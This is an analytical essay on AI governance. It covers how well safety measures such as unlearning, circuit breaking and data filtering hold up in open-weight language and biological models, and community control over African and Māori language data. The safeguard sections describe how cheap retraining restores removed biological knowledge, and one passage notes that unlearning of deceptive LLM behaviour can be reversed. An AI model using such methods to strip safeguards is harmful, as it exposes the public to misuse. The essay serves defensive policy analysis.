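In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model a little more, to scramble its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) on text about the unwanted subject and leave them alone on other text. In a variant called circuit breaking, the training pushes the new activations at right angles to the old ones, to try to erase whatever the old ones encoded. Unlearning takes much less computing than a new training run, but its effects tend to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by EleutherAI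 and the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A little more fine-tuning can then bring those abilities back.

In tamper-resistance training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and adjusts the weights so that the attacks recover less of the dangerous ability. This is meant to change how the model responds to later tampering, as well as what it answers today. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known version, TAR, out of their comparison because it is expensive and hard to get right, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent.

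Methods applied after the main training run have a poor record. In the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, retraining consistently undid them within several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Findings from May 2026 were little better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that such defences erode as an attacker keeps training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a sturdier kind of unlearning but warns against treating it as a complete guarantee.

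### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and differed mainly in whether the team had first removed text related to biological weapons from the training data. The team used fairly harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones and tested the models' knowledge of them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

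Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. A small classifier, which the team trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the rest to delete. The classifier might keep a news story about contaminated salad, for example, even though it contains two or more blocklisted terms. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which is about 8% of them.

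The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the original set of weapons-related questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

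The team then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects didn't change. Companies often fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could remove a weaker safeguard without noticing.

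The team also tried adding documents full of false information about the subject. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false documents.

Ten thousand steps is a record, but it isn't much of an obstacle. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50, and they treat it as enough to restore the lost knowledge. Their estimate assumes that the 17 hours of computing reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four of its runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170, which hardly changes the conclusion.

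O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand. They expect getting good data to be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. How much data an attacker would need is still unknown.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them when they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A user could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

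Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of a subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks the team tried. But no defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering by pointing out that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. This is a good defence when the danger is a single fact, but a weaker one when the hard part is combining many papers into a working plan, which a strong model might do for someone who could find the papers but not understand them. The 2025 experiment provides little evidence on this, since its models were small and only answered questions.

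A company that hosts a filtered model could serve it to everyone and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only for verified users. This would be another way to build the tiered access described earlier.

### Biological models without viruses

Some AI models train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins, and developers typically publish the weights. The usual safeguard is to filter the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and anything on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, which models whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as not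 wanting to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Both models performed noticeably worse on viruses as a result of the filtering.

Black and colleagues then retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes. The retrained model became a little better than chance at predicting which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. So retraining recovered some of the ability, but an attacker with access to the specialised tool would have had little reason to retrain Evo 2.

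Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. Retraining raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. A bigger problem for data filtering is that the researchers got 0.159 from the model's internal activations without retraining it, so Evo 2 had apparently learned something useful about viruses from the rest of its data. These correlations are weak, and Wei and colleagues say that the ability is modest and not readily exploitable.

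Neither group could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, because none exists. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made that kind of comparison with protein models, training five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect on viral predictions grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations.

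Retraining on the missing data then restored nearly everything.

| Filtered model | Processor time for the retraining | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* language model, 6.9 billion parameters | 10 hours | $50 | Lost knowledge restored, by the later team's reading |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 29 hours | $116 | Predictions about mutations close to an unfiltered model's |
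| Largest protein model of the 2026 study, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 | Full recovery at predicting viral sequences |

The costs assume a rental price of $4 or $5 per processor-hour and exclude the cost of finding the data. In the protein study, the costs rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect of filtering.

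Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models. It concludes that when both the weights and the data are public, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

### Grading biological data by hazard

If computing is cheap and skill is getting easier to acquire, the data are the remaining obstacle. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting new biological data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

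| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Only for people with verified identities |
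| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | How altered viruses become worse than the natural ones | As for level 3, with screening beforehand |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already handles patient records this way. Scientists who trained a model on the most hazardous data would also have to leave its weights in the environment.

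An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines because researchers sometimes wait months for access to human genetic data under existing American rules. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

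The proposal covers only new data, so it would not have prevented any of the retraining described above, which used public sequences. It could help with data that nobody has collected yet, especially measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such measurements, but admit that some models already predict how successful a virus will be from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the levels will need revising.

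The retraining studies partly support this assumption. In the protein study, models became good at a family of viruses only by training on that family, so withholding the data does limit what a model can do. But Wei and colleagues found that knowledge carries over easily between closely related species, so a rule that restricted data on a short list of named viruses would achieve little.

An advantage of controlling data instead of models is that an approved vaccine laboratory could download a filtered open model and add the missing knowledge itself. Honest users would be delayed but wouldn't lose the ability. However, laboratories that can't get approval would go without that knowledge, and everyone would be at risk if other countries didn't adopt similar rules, because a single public copy of a dataset would let anyone add the knowledge back.

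### Finer filters and removable modules

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous fragments in the documents that remain. OpenAI meant to train GPT-2 on English text, for example, but it learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead, so that the model still learned from the surrounding text. Their paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

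The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology, but no measurable ability in subjects further from medicine. Undoing the filter took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading form of unlearning. The filtered model was also easier to teach to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could easily tell familiar text from unfamiliar. Filtering could have made this harder, since a model might need to understand a danger to avoid it.

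*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to put dangerous knowledge in parts of a model that the developer can delete. The researchers added small modules to a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the rest of the network. Deleting that module afterwards removed most of the model's virology ability. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering the training data.

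Modular training costs less than filtering for a developer that wants several versions of a model, because one run supplies every combination of abilities, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. The developer could publish the model without its virology module and host the complete version for vetted biologists. But Roland and colleagues tested the method against an attacker with only about half a million tokens of text, some 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with more text to recover part of what they removed.

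Commercial practice is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves harm-specific detection to future work.

### When removal could replace closure

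Filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text, such as detailed virology. A developer can find most of the relevant documents, and a model trained without them can still write letters or explain how blood circulates.

Hacking is different because it requires reading code, finding errors, understanding networks and planning long tasks, and customers buy coding models for exactly those skills. If a developer deleted everything about hacking, the model would still program well, and a user could give it a security manual. Removing the ability more thoroughly would make the model worse at programming. Filtering the original training data would also miss what the model learns in later training, which is where all of GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from.

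The modular experiment doesn't overturn this, despite its cybersecurity module. That module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar text, which is very different from breaking into a network. Lisp stood in for a niche or private body of code, and removing one rare language is much easier than removing the ability to program.

Behaviour is also hard to filter out. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke than unfiltered ones, and such filters can also remove the speech of minorities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so deleting a small set of documents wouldn't prevent either. Unlearning does no better. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a few dozen examples were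 enough to reverse the removal of deceptive tendencies.

A developer could therefore publish a filtered model instead of keeping it closed if the model's only serious danger is a narrow body of knowledge and the material needed to restore that knowledge is hard to obtain. Unpublished laboratory know-how might meet the second condition, but published viral sequences and anything a user can paste into a prompt do not. Before release, the developer should pay outsiders to try to restore the ability on a realistic budget. A safeguard that costs $80 to undo would not stop an attacker with millions of dollars, the kind OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

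Publishing a model may still be justified if its safeguard fails this test, because the decision depends on the marginal risk of the retrained model. Evo 2's filter was easy to partly undo, but the retrained model was still worse than an existing tool on the one task where Black and colleagues compared the two. That evidence suggests that publishing Evo 2 added little danger. The same reasoning would count against publishing a much stronger biological model with the same filter if retraining made it better than anything else available.

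## Community control over language and cultural data

Some communities want to keep their data out of other people's models because they expect outsiders to profit from it or use it in ways the community would refuse. This concern has little to do with the dangerous knowledge that developers try to filter out of their own training data. Most disputes over such data are about language. A model has to learn spoken Māori or Dholuo from recordings of people speaking it, and many languages have few recordings.

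Data sovereignty is a community's authority over the data that come from it and over what people build with those data. Open release gives most of that authority away, because a community that has given up its rights to a set of recordings can't later object to how people use them.

### How equal terms can favour richer users

Most open licences give everyone the same rights. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this is unfair when some users have far more resources than others. Chijioke Okorie teaches law at the University of Pretoria, and Melissa Omino heads CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

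Okorie and Omino tell the story of four African language specialists who build a dataset in 20 languages with colleagues from several countries. Their funder publishes it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that lets owners give up all their rights. A global technology company uses the data to make a translation tool, then charges more than many of the contributors can afford. Okorie and Omino based the story on years of conversations with African researchers and start-ups. They don't name a company that did this, so the story explains the problem without showing how common it is.

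If an open licence lets a larger company use the specialists' dataset, their own tool may come too late. They still have the data, as a defender of open licences can point out, and could build a cheaper tool. But suppose a Kenyan start-up needs two years to turn a public dataset into a transcription service, and a large company with its own data centres needs three months. The company can sign up the government and the schools before the start-up has anything to sell. Omino said in *The NOODL license*, a talk from February 2025, that this turns African developers into data collectors for other people's products.

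Open licences challenge private ownership, but they also let powerful firms absorb shared resources without giving anything back. Open Future has called this problem the "Paradox of Open" since 2020. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, makes the same argument. It says colonisation held back Māori people's ability to innovate, and that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open source technology. It wrote that by simply publishing its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

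Okorie and Omino also rely on a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat people with visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. By the same reasoning, a licence shouldn't treat a university group in Kenya as if it had a technology company's computers. The comparison is imperfect because the court removed a barrier for the disadvantaged group, whereas a licence with stricter terms for rich users adds a barrier for those users. Such terms help poorer communities only if the rich users pay instead of going elsewhere.

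One complaint is that contributors get no share of the money their data earn. The other is about authority, because nobody asked the speakers for permission. This second complaint would still apply if the company gave its tool away.

### The CARE principles

The best-known statement of both concerns is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019. They complement an older set of rules for scientific data called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to use but leaves open who benefits and who decides. CARE stands for:

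- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, for instance through better services or new businesses.
- **Authority to control.** They have the right to govern data about their people, lands and cultures, including who gets access.
- **Responsibility.** Anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports the people concerned, and should help them build their own skills and infrastructure.
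- **Ethics.** Indigenous peoples' own values should guide judgements about harm and benefit, including those of future uses.

A set of Māori recordings could meet the FAIR rules by being well documented and free to download in a standard format, but it would still fail CARE's "authority to control" principle if nobody had asked the speakers' tribes. CARE allows open release if a people decides to publish. But the principles don't settle what happens when members of a community disagree, and they create no legal rights. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also supports their control over oral traditions and other cultural heritage, but a company can't be sued simply for ignoring it.

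### Te Hiku's recogniser and its licence

Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes and has broadcast in Māori since 1990. Its paper *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts how Te Hiku digitised thousands of hours of old recordings and then found that transcribing them by hand was too slow. In 2018 it began teaching computers to do the work. The software had to learn from speech matched to text, so Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and it collected more than 300 hours in ten days. It attributes this success partly to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station.

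The chip company Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku uses, reported in 2024 that the resulting recogniser was 92% accurate. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure, a word error rate of 10%, or about ten mistakes per hundred words. The rate was 27% before Te Hiku increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and adopted a newer design. Te Hiku made the test itself, so these numbers are hard to compare with other companies' results.

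Leoni and colleagues also describe a version that Te Hiku refused to release even though its error rate had improved. In the Far North, speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial audio that switched between languages. A company that looked only at the average score might have released the faulty version. The case offers a practical argument for community control, because the people who checked the output knew the dialect and were accountable to its speakers.

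Te Hiku shares its data and tools under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than the owner. The licence requires users to respect the people the data come from, and any benefit must go back to those people. Te Hiku doesn't publish Māori data openly but considers requests for access under Māori custom. It calls the licence a work in progress.

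Applicants therefore can't tell beforehand what they may do or what it will cost, whereas a standard licence is supposed to specify both. Te Hiku accepts this because it wants to know who is asking and why. Its approach suits an organisation with a clear constituency and staff to handle requests, but a university with one dataset and no permanent staff would struggle to copy it.

### The dispute over Whisper

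In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. The true amount may be smaller, because OpenAI says the software it used to identify the language of the audio mistook a lot of English for Welsh. OpenAI published the weights and the code to run them, but not the audio.

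Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In it, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called Whisper's ability to transcribe many languages "ground-breaking", but asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous data and who had given it access. They also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build something from the data "and then open source the derivation" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

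For Papa Reo, OpenAI made matters worse by publishing Whisper's weights, an act people usually treat as generous. OpenAI was giving away something it had built from other people's speech, and nobody could take the copies back. The complaint about authority is much stronger here than in Okorie and Omino's story, while the complaint about money is weaker because anyone, including Te Hiku, could download Whisper for free.

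On Hugging Face, a user asked for versions of Whisper retrained without Māori (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). Sanchit Gandhi, who replied for Hugging Face, explained that only OpenAI could do this because no one else had the training data. Whisper predicts a language marker before it transcribes, so he suggested setting the probability of the Māori marker to zero as a workaround. This stops one copy of the model from labelling speech as Māori but removes nothing the model has learned, and every other user would have to make the same change.

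Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku replied that the group wanted to know what OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. The group didn't want the audio itself. OpenAI could have answered without retraining anything. Removing Māori altogether would also have harmed people who used Whisper for Māori, because they would have lost it. Indigenous experts told Chandran that such tools can help revive their languages, but that taking data without consent risks abuse and distortion of their culture.

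### The two tiers of the Nwulite Obodo licence

Te Hiku decides case by case, whereas Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wanted a standard licence that any African dataset owner could use. In September 2024 they launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for building up the community. The licence has the credit and share-alike rules of some Creative Commons licences, but users' obligations depend on where they are.

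| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Citizens and residents of any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income | Everyone else |
| Payment | None | Money or another benefit, before using the data |
| Credit | Required | Required |
| Modified data | Must carry NOODL or a compatible licence | The same |
| Passing data on | Within developing countries; exporters must check where the recipient is | Recipients get the same terms |

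The definition of the first group comes from CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* and *noodl* (Tarkowski, 2026), an evaluation by Open Future's strategy director. Mozilla commissioned the evaluation and had supported the licence's development. In her 2025 talk, Omino described three tiers: CC0 terms for African developers, an ordinary Creative Commons licence for other developing countries, and negotiation for large technology companies. The later descriptions have only two groups of users.

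Accounts of the licence's terms on commercial use also conflict. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they make from the data only outside those countries. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, a start-up in Kisumu could not sell Kenyans a Dholuo app built from the data, although the equity argument is meant to protect that kind of local business.

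The dataset's provider decides what a high-income user must give. This could be money, time on a powerful computer, training, or a place for the dataset's creators on the project that uses it. The licence comes with a "split sheet", on which contributors record what each did and agree on percentages.

Payments to individuals will often be small. If a company paid $20,000 for a dataset with 59 speakers and the split sheet gave the speakers half, each would get about $170. Computing time or scholarships might help the community more. Either way, the benefit goes to the dataset's creators, not to the local start-up that now has to compete with the company. The licence is therefore a better remedy for unpaid contributors than for local developers crowded out by rivals.

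### When data change hands or train a model

A company in a high-income country can't avoid owing a benefit by getting the data from someone in a developing country. As CIPIT describes the rules, each new recipient receives the licence directly from the provider, on the terms for its tier. If a Nairobi laboratory sends its corrected copy of a dataset to a firm in Munich, the laboratory must check where the firm is, and the firm owes a benefit before it uses the copy. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but gets it back by correcting the violation within 30 days.

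Countries can also change tier. If the World Bank reclassifies a country as high-income, users there have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement.

The share-alike rule is harder to apply to trained models, because a model may contain what it learned from a recording but no copy of it. The rule covers "adapted material", which CIPIT defines as material derived from the dataset and modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. Neither CIPIT nor Tarkowski explains whether a trained model counts. The answer may vary by country, since some countries let developers train on copyrighted works without permission.

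If a model counts as a derivative of its training data, anyone who shares it must use NOODL or a similar licence, so a developer couldn't publish a fifty-language model under the MIT licence if the data for even one language came from a NOODL dataset. If it doesn't count, the Nairobi laboratory could train a model for free and publish the weights, and the Munich firm could download them without owing the benefit it would owe for training on the data itself. BigScience dealt with a similar gap in BLOOM's licence by stating that a model trained on BLOOM's outputs is a derivative.

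### The first datasets

A group of Dholuo speakers in western Kenya was the first community to adopt NOODL. Researchers at Maseno University held workshops on the available licences, and community representatives helped choose NOODL. In October and November 2025 the project recorded 51 hours of speech from 59 people, according to the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025).

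The dataset's own page weakens the licence. It says users from developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community, and suggests language-learning apps, translation tools and scholarships. CIPIT, by contrast, describes a duty to pay or provide a benefit first. A company's lawyer who read only that page could reasonably conclude that the company owed nothing.

NOODL already covered more than one dataset when Tarkowski called it "a single license applied to a single dataset" in April 2026. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026), with about four and a half hours of speech from two people, had come out under the licence in February. Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts both that dataset and the one Tarkowski described, also lists a small Mada–French collection under NOODL, and its *Amara Hub* page lists recordings of Ugandan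 radio. These additions don't change Tarkowski's main conclusion that the licence is still an experiment. He gives no example of a high-income user who has paid or shared anything under it, and he says more examples would help people understand how benefit-sharing should work.

The Lingala dataset has extra rules. It is for research only, and users may not apply it to generative AI or make derivative works without the owner's permission. The Dholuo dataset isn't limited to research, but users may not clone the speakers' voices or train models that imitate them. Users may not re-share either dataset, although NOODL itself allows re-sharing. People who see the NOODL label therefore still have to read each dataset's page to find out what they may do.

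NOODL currently gives the Dholuo community little bargaining power, because companies can get Dholuo speech recordings elsewhere. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* contains 120 hours under CC0, though volunteers have checked only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announced another openly licensed collection that includes Dholuo.

### Who decides for a language

A licence gives control to the rights holder, which may not be the community. Omino explains that the person who makes a recording owns its copyright. NOODL's drafters expect the provider to consult the speakers about benefits, but Tarkowski points out that the licence can't enforce this. Fifty-nine people and some representatives also can't easily speak for more than four million Dholuo speakers.

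A community can be worse off when the wrong owner controls data in its language than when no one does. Masakhane, a network of African AI researchers, built translation tools from JW300, a dataset that included texts in many African languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Masakhane abandoned the dataset after Omino's centre found that the site's copyright notice forbade text and data mining. The copyright terms of an American religious organisation had kept African researchers from using texts in their own languages.

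Supporters of community licences can answer that open release has the same problem of representation, because a funder who insists on CC0 decides for everyone, and nobody can reverse the decision. A community licence also covers only particular recordings, not the language itself, so Dholuo speakers who prefer open data can record themselves for Common Voice, as 46 people have done. I think this is a good answer to the charge that such licences silence dissenters, but it also means a few contributors can undo the bargaining power of the rest.

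### Geography as a measure of need

Under NOODL, a large Chinese technology company counts as a user from a developing country. Tarkowski argues that Chinese and American companies should face the same terms, because both countries have AI companies with concentrated power. Even if the World Bank moved China into the high-income group, Chinese companies would still have the five-year grace period.

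The line is also unfair to some people with few resources. CIPIT's definition requires both citizenship of and residence in a developing country, so it would exclude a Kenyan doctoral student in Berlin. Okorie and Omino describe the group more loosely, as users "in or from" such countries. A poor university in Portugal would have to provide a benefit even though a rich bank in Lagos would not.

The South African research company Lelapa AI wanted to favour Africa alone, because power is unequal within the developing world too, so it wrote its own licence. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) presents the licence along with a dataset of isiXhosa speech. The licence solves the Chinese problem but not the Lagos one, and under it a small laboratory in Bolivia has to pay as an outsider.

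The best argument for basing terms on geography is that location is easy to check, whereas companies can hide their wealth in subsidiaries. Providers can also ask a poor foreign university for something modest, such as credit and a copy of the results. Even so, a revenue limit like the one in Kimi K3's licence, which counts a whole corporate group's income, would identify powerful users more accurately. A licence could charge only large companies and let small ones use the data for free, wherever they are based.

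### Clashes with other licences and with funders

NOODL can't be open source in the usual sense, because it breaks the rule against discriminating between users. It is also hard to combine with other share-alike licences. MakerereNLP, a project that collected text and speech in African languages, published its data under a Creative Commons licence that requires modified versions to stay free for everyone on the same terms. NOODL requires modified versions to keep its charge for high-income users. A researcher who merged MakerereNLP's data with a NOODL-licensed collection couldn't publish the result without breaking one of the licences.

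Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion and propose better guidance and tools that check whether licences are compatible. Ordinary licences already cause confusion. In her workshops, Okorie found that many language researchers were using open licences they didn't fully understand.

Funders are a bigger obstacle. Many require grantees to release data under CC0, so a research team may have given up its choice of licence before it meets any speakers. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose. A funder can fairly reply that it paid for the collection so that everyone could use it, as supporters of openness say about publicly funded software. But the speakers also contributed, and the funder doesn't own their language. European research funding already lets projects withhold data for a good reason, and a community's refusal could count as one. In *CC Licenses,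 Data Governance, and the African Context*, Creative Commons even asks whether it should redefine openness.

### The risk of fewer tools

A company building a model that covers a hundred languages might have to negotiate separately over the data for each one. It may leave out the languages with the fewest speakers, since those would be the least profitable to negotiate over. Their speakers would keep control of the data but have no software that works in their language.

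Te Hiku shows that a community can build good tools for itself, but it began with decades of recordings, won government grants and had 11 people working on data science. The Dholuo dataset has about an eighth as much speech as Te Hiku's recogniser started with. NOODL lets Kenyan developers use the dataset for free, and Omino says the communities do want to share, but not on terms that harm them.

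How much a community can ask for depends on what other data exists in its language. Dholuo already has open data, so restricting one more dataset will not deprive speakers of tools or earn them much. If a language has no other recordings, its community has more leverage but also more to lose if companies refuse its terms. That community might do better to ask for free use of the finished tool than for money. NOODL allows this because the provider chooses the benefit, and free use would directly address the price of the translation tool in Okorie and Omino's story.

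### Scraping

Whisper's developers collected audio from the web without negotiating over the Māori recordings. A licence doesn't prevent this if the law lets companies train on public recordings anyway, or if nobody finds out that they did. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. Meanwhile, researchers who respect the rules lose access to data, as Masakhane did when it gave up JW300.

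They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. A sensible first step would be to require developers to disclose the information Mahelona asked for. If developers had to say where their recordings came from, communities could at least find out whether a company had used theirs. The Open Source Initiative asks for much the same information in its definition of open source AI, so advocates of openness and of community control could both support this rule.

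### Mozilla Data Collective

Another way to find out who uses a dataset is to require people to identify themselves before they download it. Mozilla Foundation (2026) describes Mozilla Data Collective, a platform it introduced in November 2025 and turned into a separate British social enterprise in May 2026. By then, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages.

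Uploaders choose the terms for their data. They can use CC0, NOODL or their own licence, and can require each applicant to explain the intended use and wait for approval. They can also charge for access. The platform adds a 5% fee to the price, so the buyer of a $10,000 dataset pays $10,500 and the uploader receives $10,000. Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, according to Pangeanic, a company that supplies them. In Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025), the platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, said the aim was "actually fair value exchange around data".

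This solves some of NOODL's problems. A community can set a price for large companies and waive it for students, without relying on the World Bank's list. Users have accounts and accept a contract, so the provider knows who is responsible if something goes wrong. The Mozilla Foundation also lists technical measures such as watermarks and tags specific to each user, which could help show whose copy leaked.

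But the provider must still do most of the enforcement. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to trace the people in a dataset, or to host copies elsewhere unless the licence allows it. Mozilla can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules, and that user must then delete the data, subject to the dataset's licence. But Mozilla has no obligation to get involved in a dispute between a user and a provider, so a university in Kenya might have to pursue an American company alone. The platform also gives control to the uploader, who may not speak for the community, and it can't stop anyone from scraping the same language from YouTube.

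It also creates a new dependence. Te Hiku built its own websites and apps partly to keep outside platforms from controlling how it stored and shared its material. A community that relies on Mozilla has more say than one that posts its recordings on Facebook, but Mozilla can still change or shut down the service.

Once a dataset has been downloaded, neither a contract nor a watermark can bring it back. Te Hiku avoids this problem by keeping its recordings and offering transcription as an online service, so customers receive only transcripts. Few small communities could afford to run the servers. Mozilla could instead run a secure research environment for them, like the one proposed for hazardous virus data. A company would train its model there and take the weights away, so the contract would have to cover use of the weights as well as the recordings.

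## Limiting models that are used against vulnerable people

Some harms from AI fall mainly on particular groups. The best documented is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, which mostly depicts women and girls. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators add considerably to this harm. People also use these tools to make child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted over 260 times as many AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025 as in 2024 (cited in Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*).

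### How a small file adapts an image model

Retraining every weight in an image generator takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify them. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid W of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million. We might train two narrow grids, B (4,000 by 16) and A (16 by 4,000). Their product BA is a grid of corrections the same size as W, and the layer becomes W + BA. B and A together contain 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

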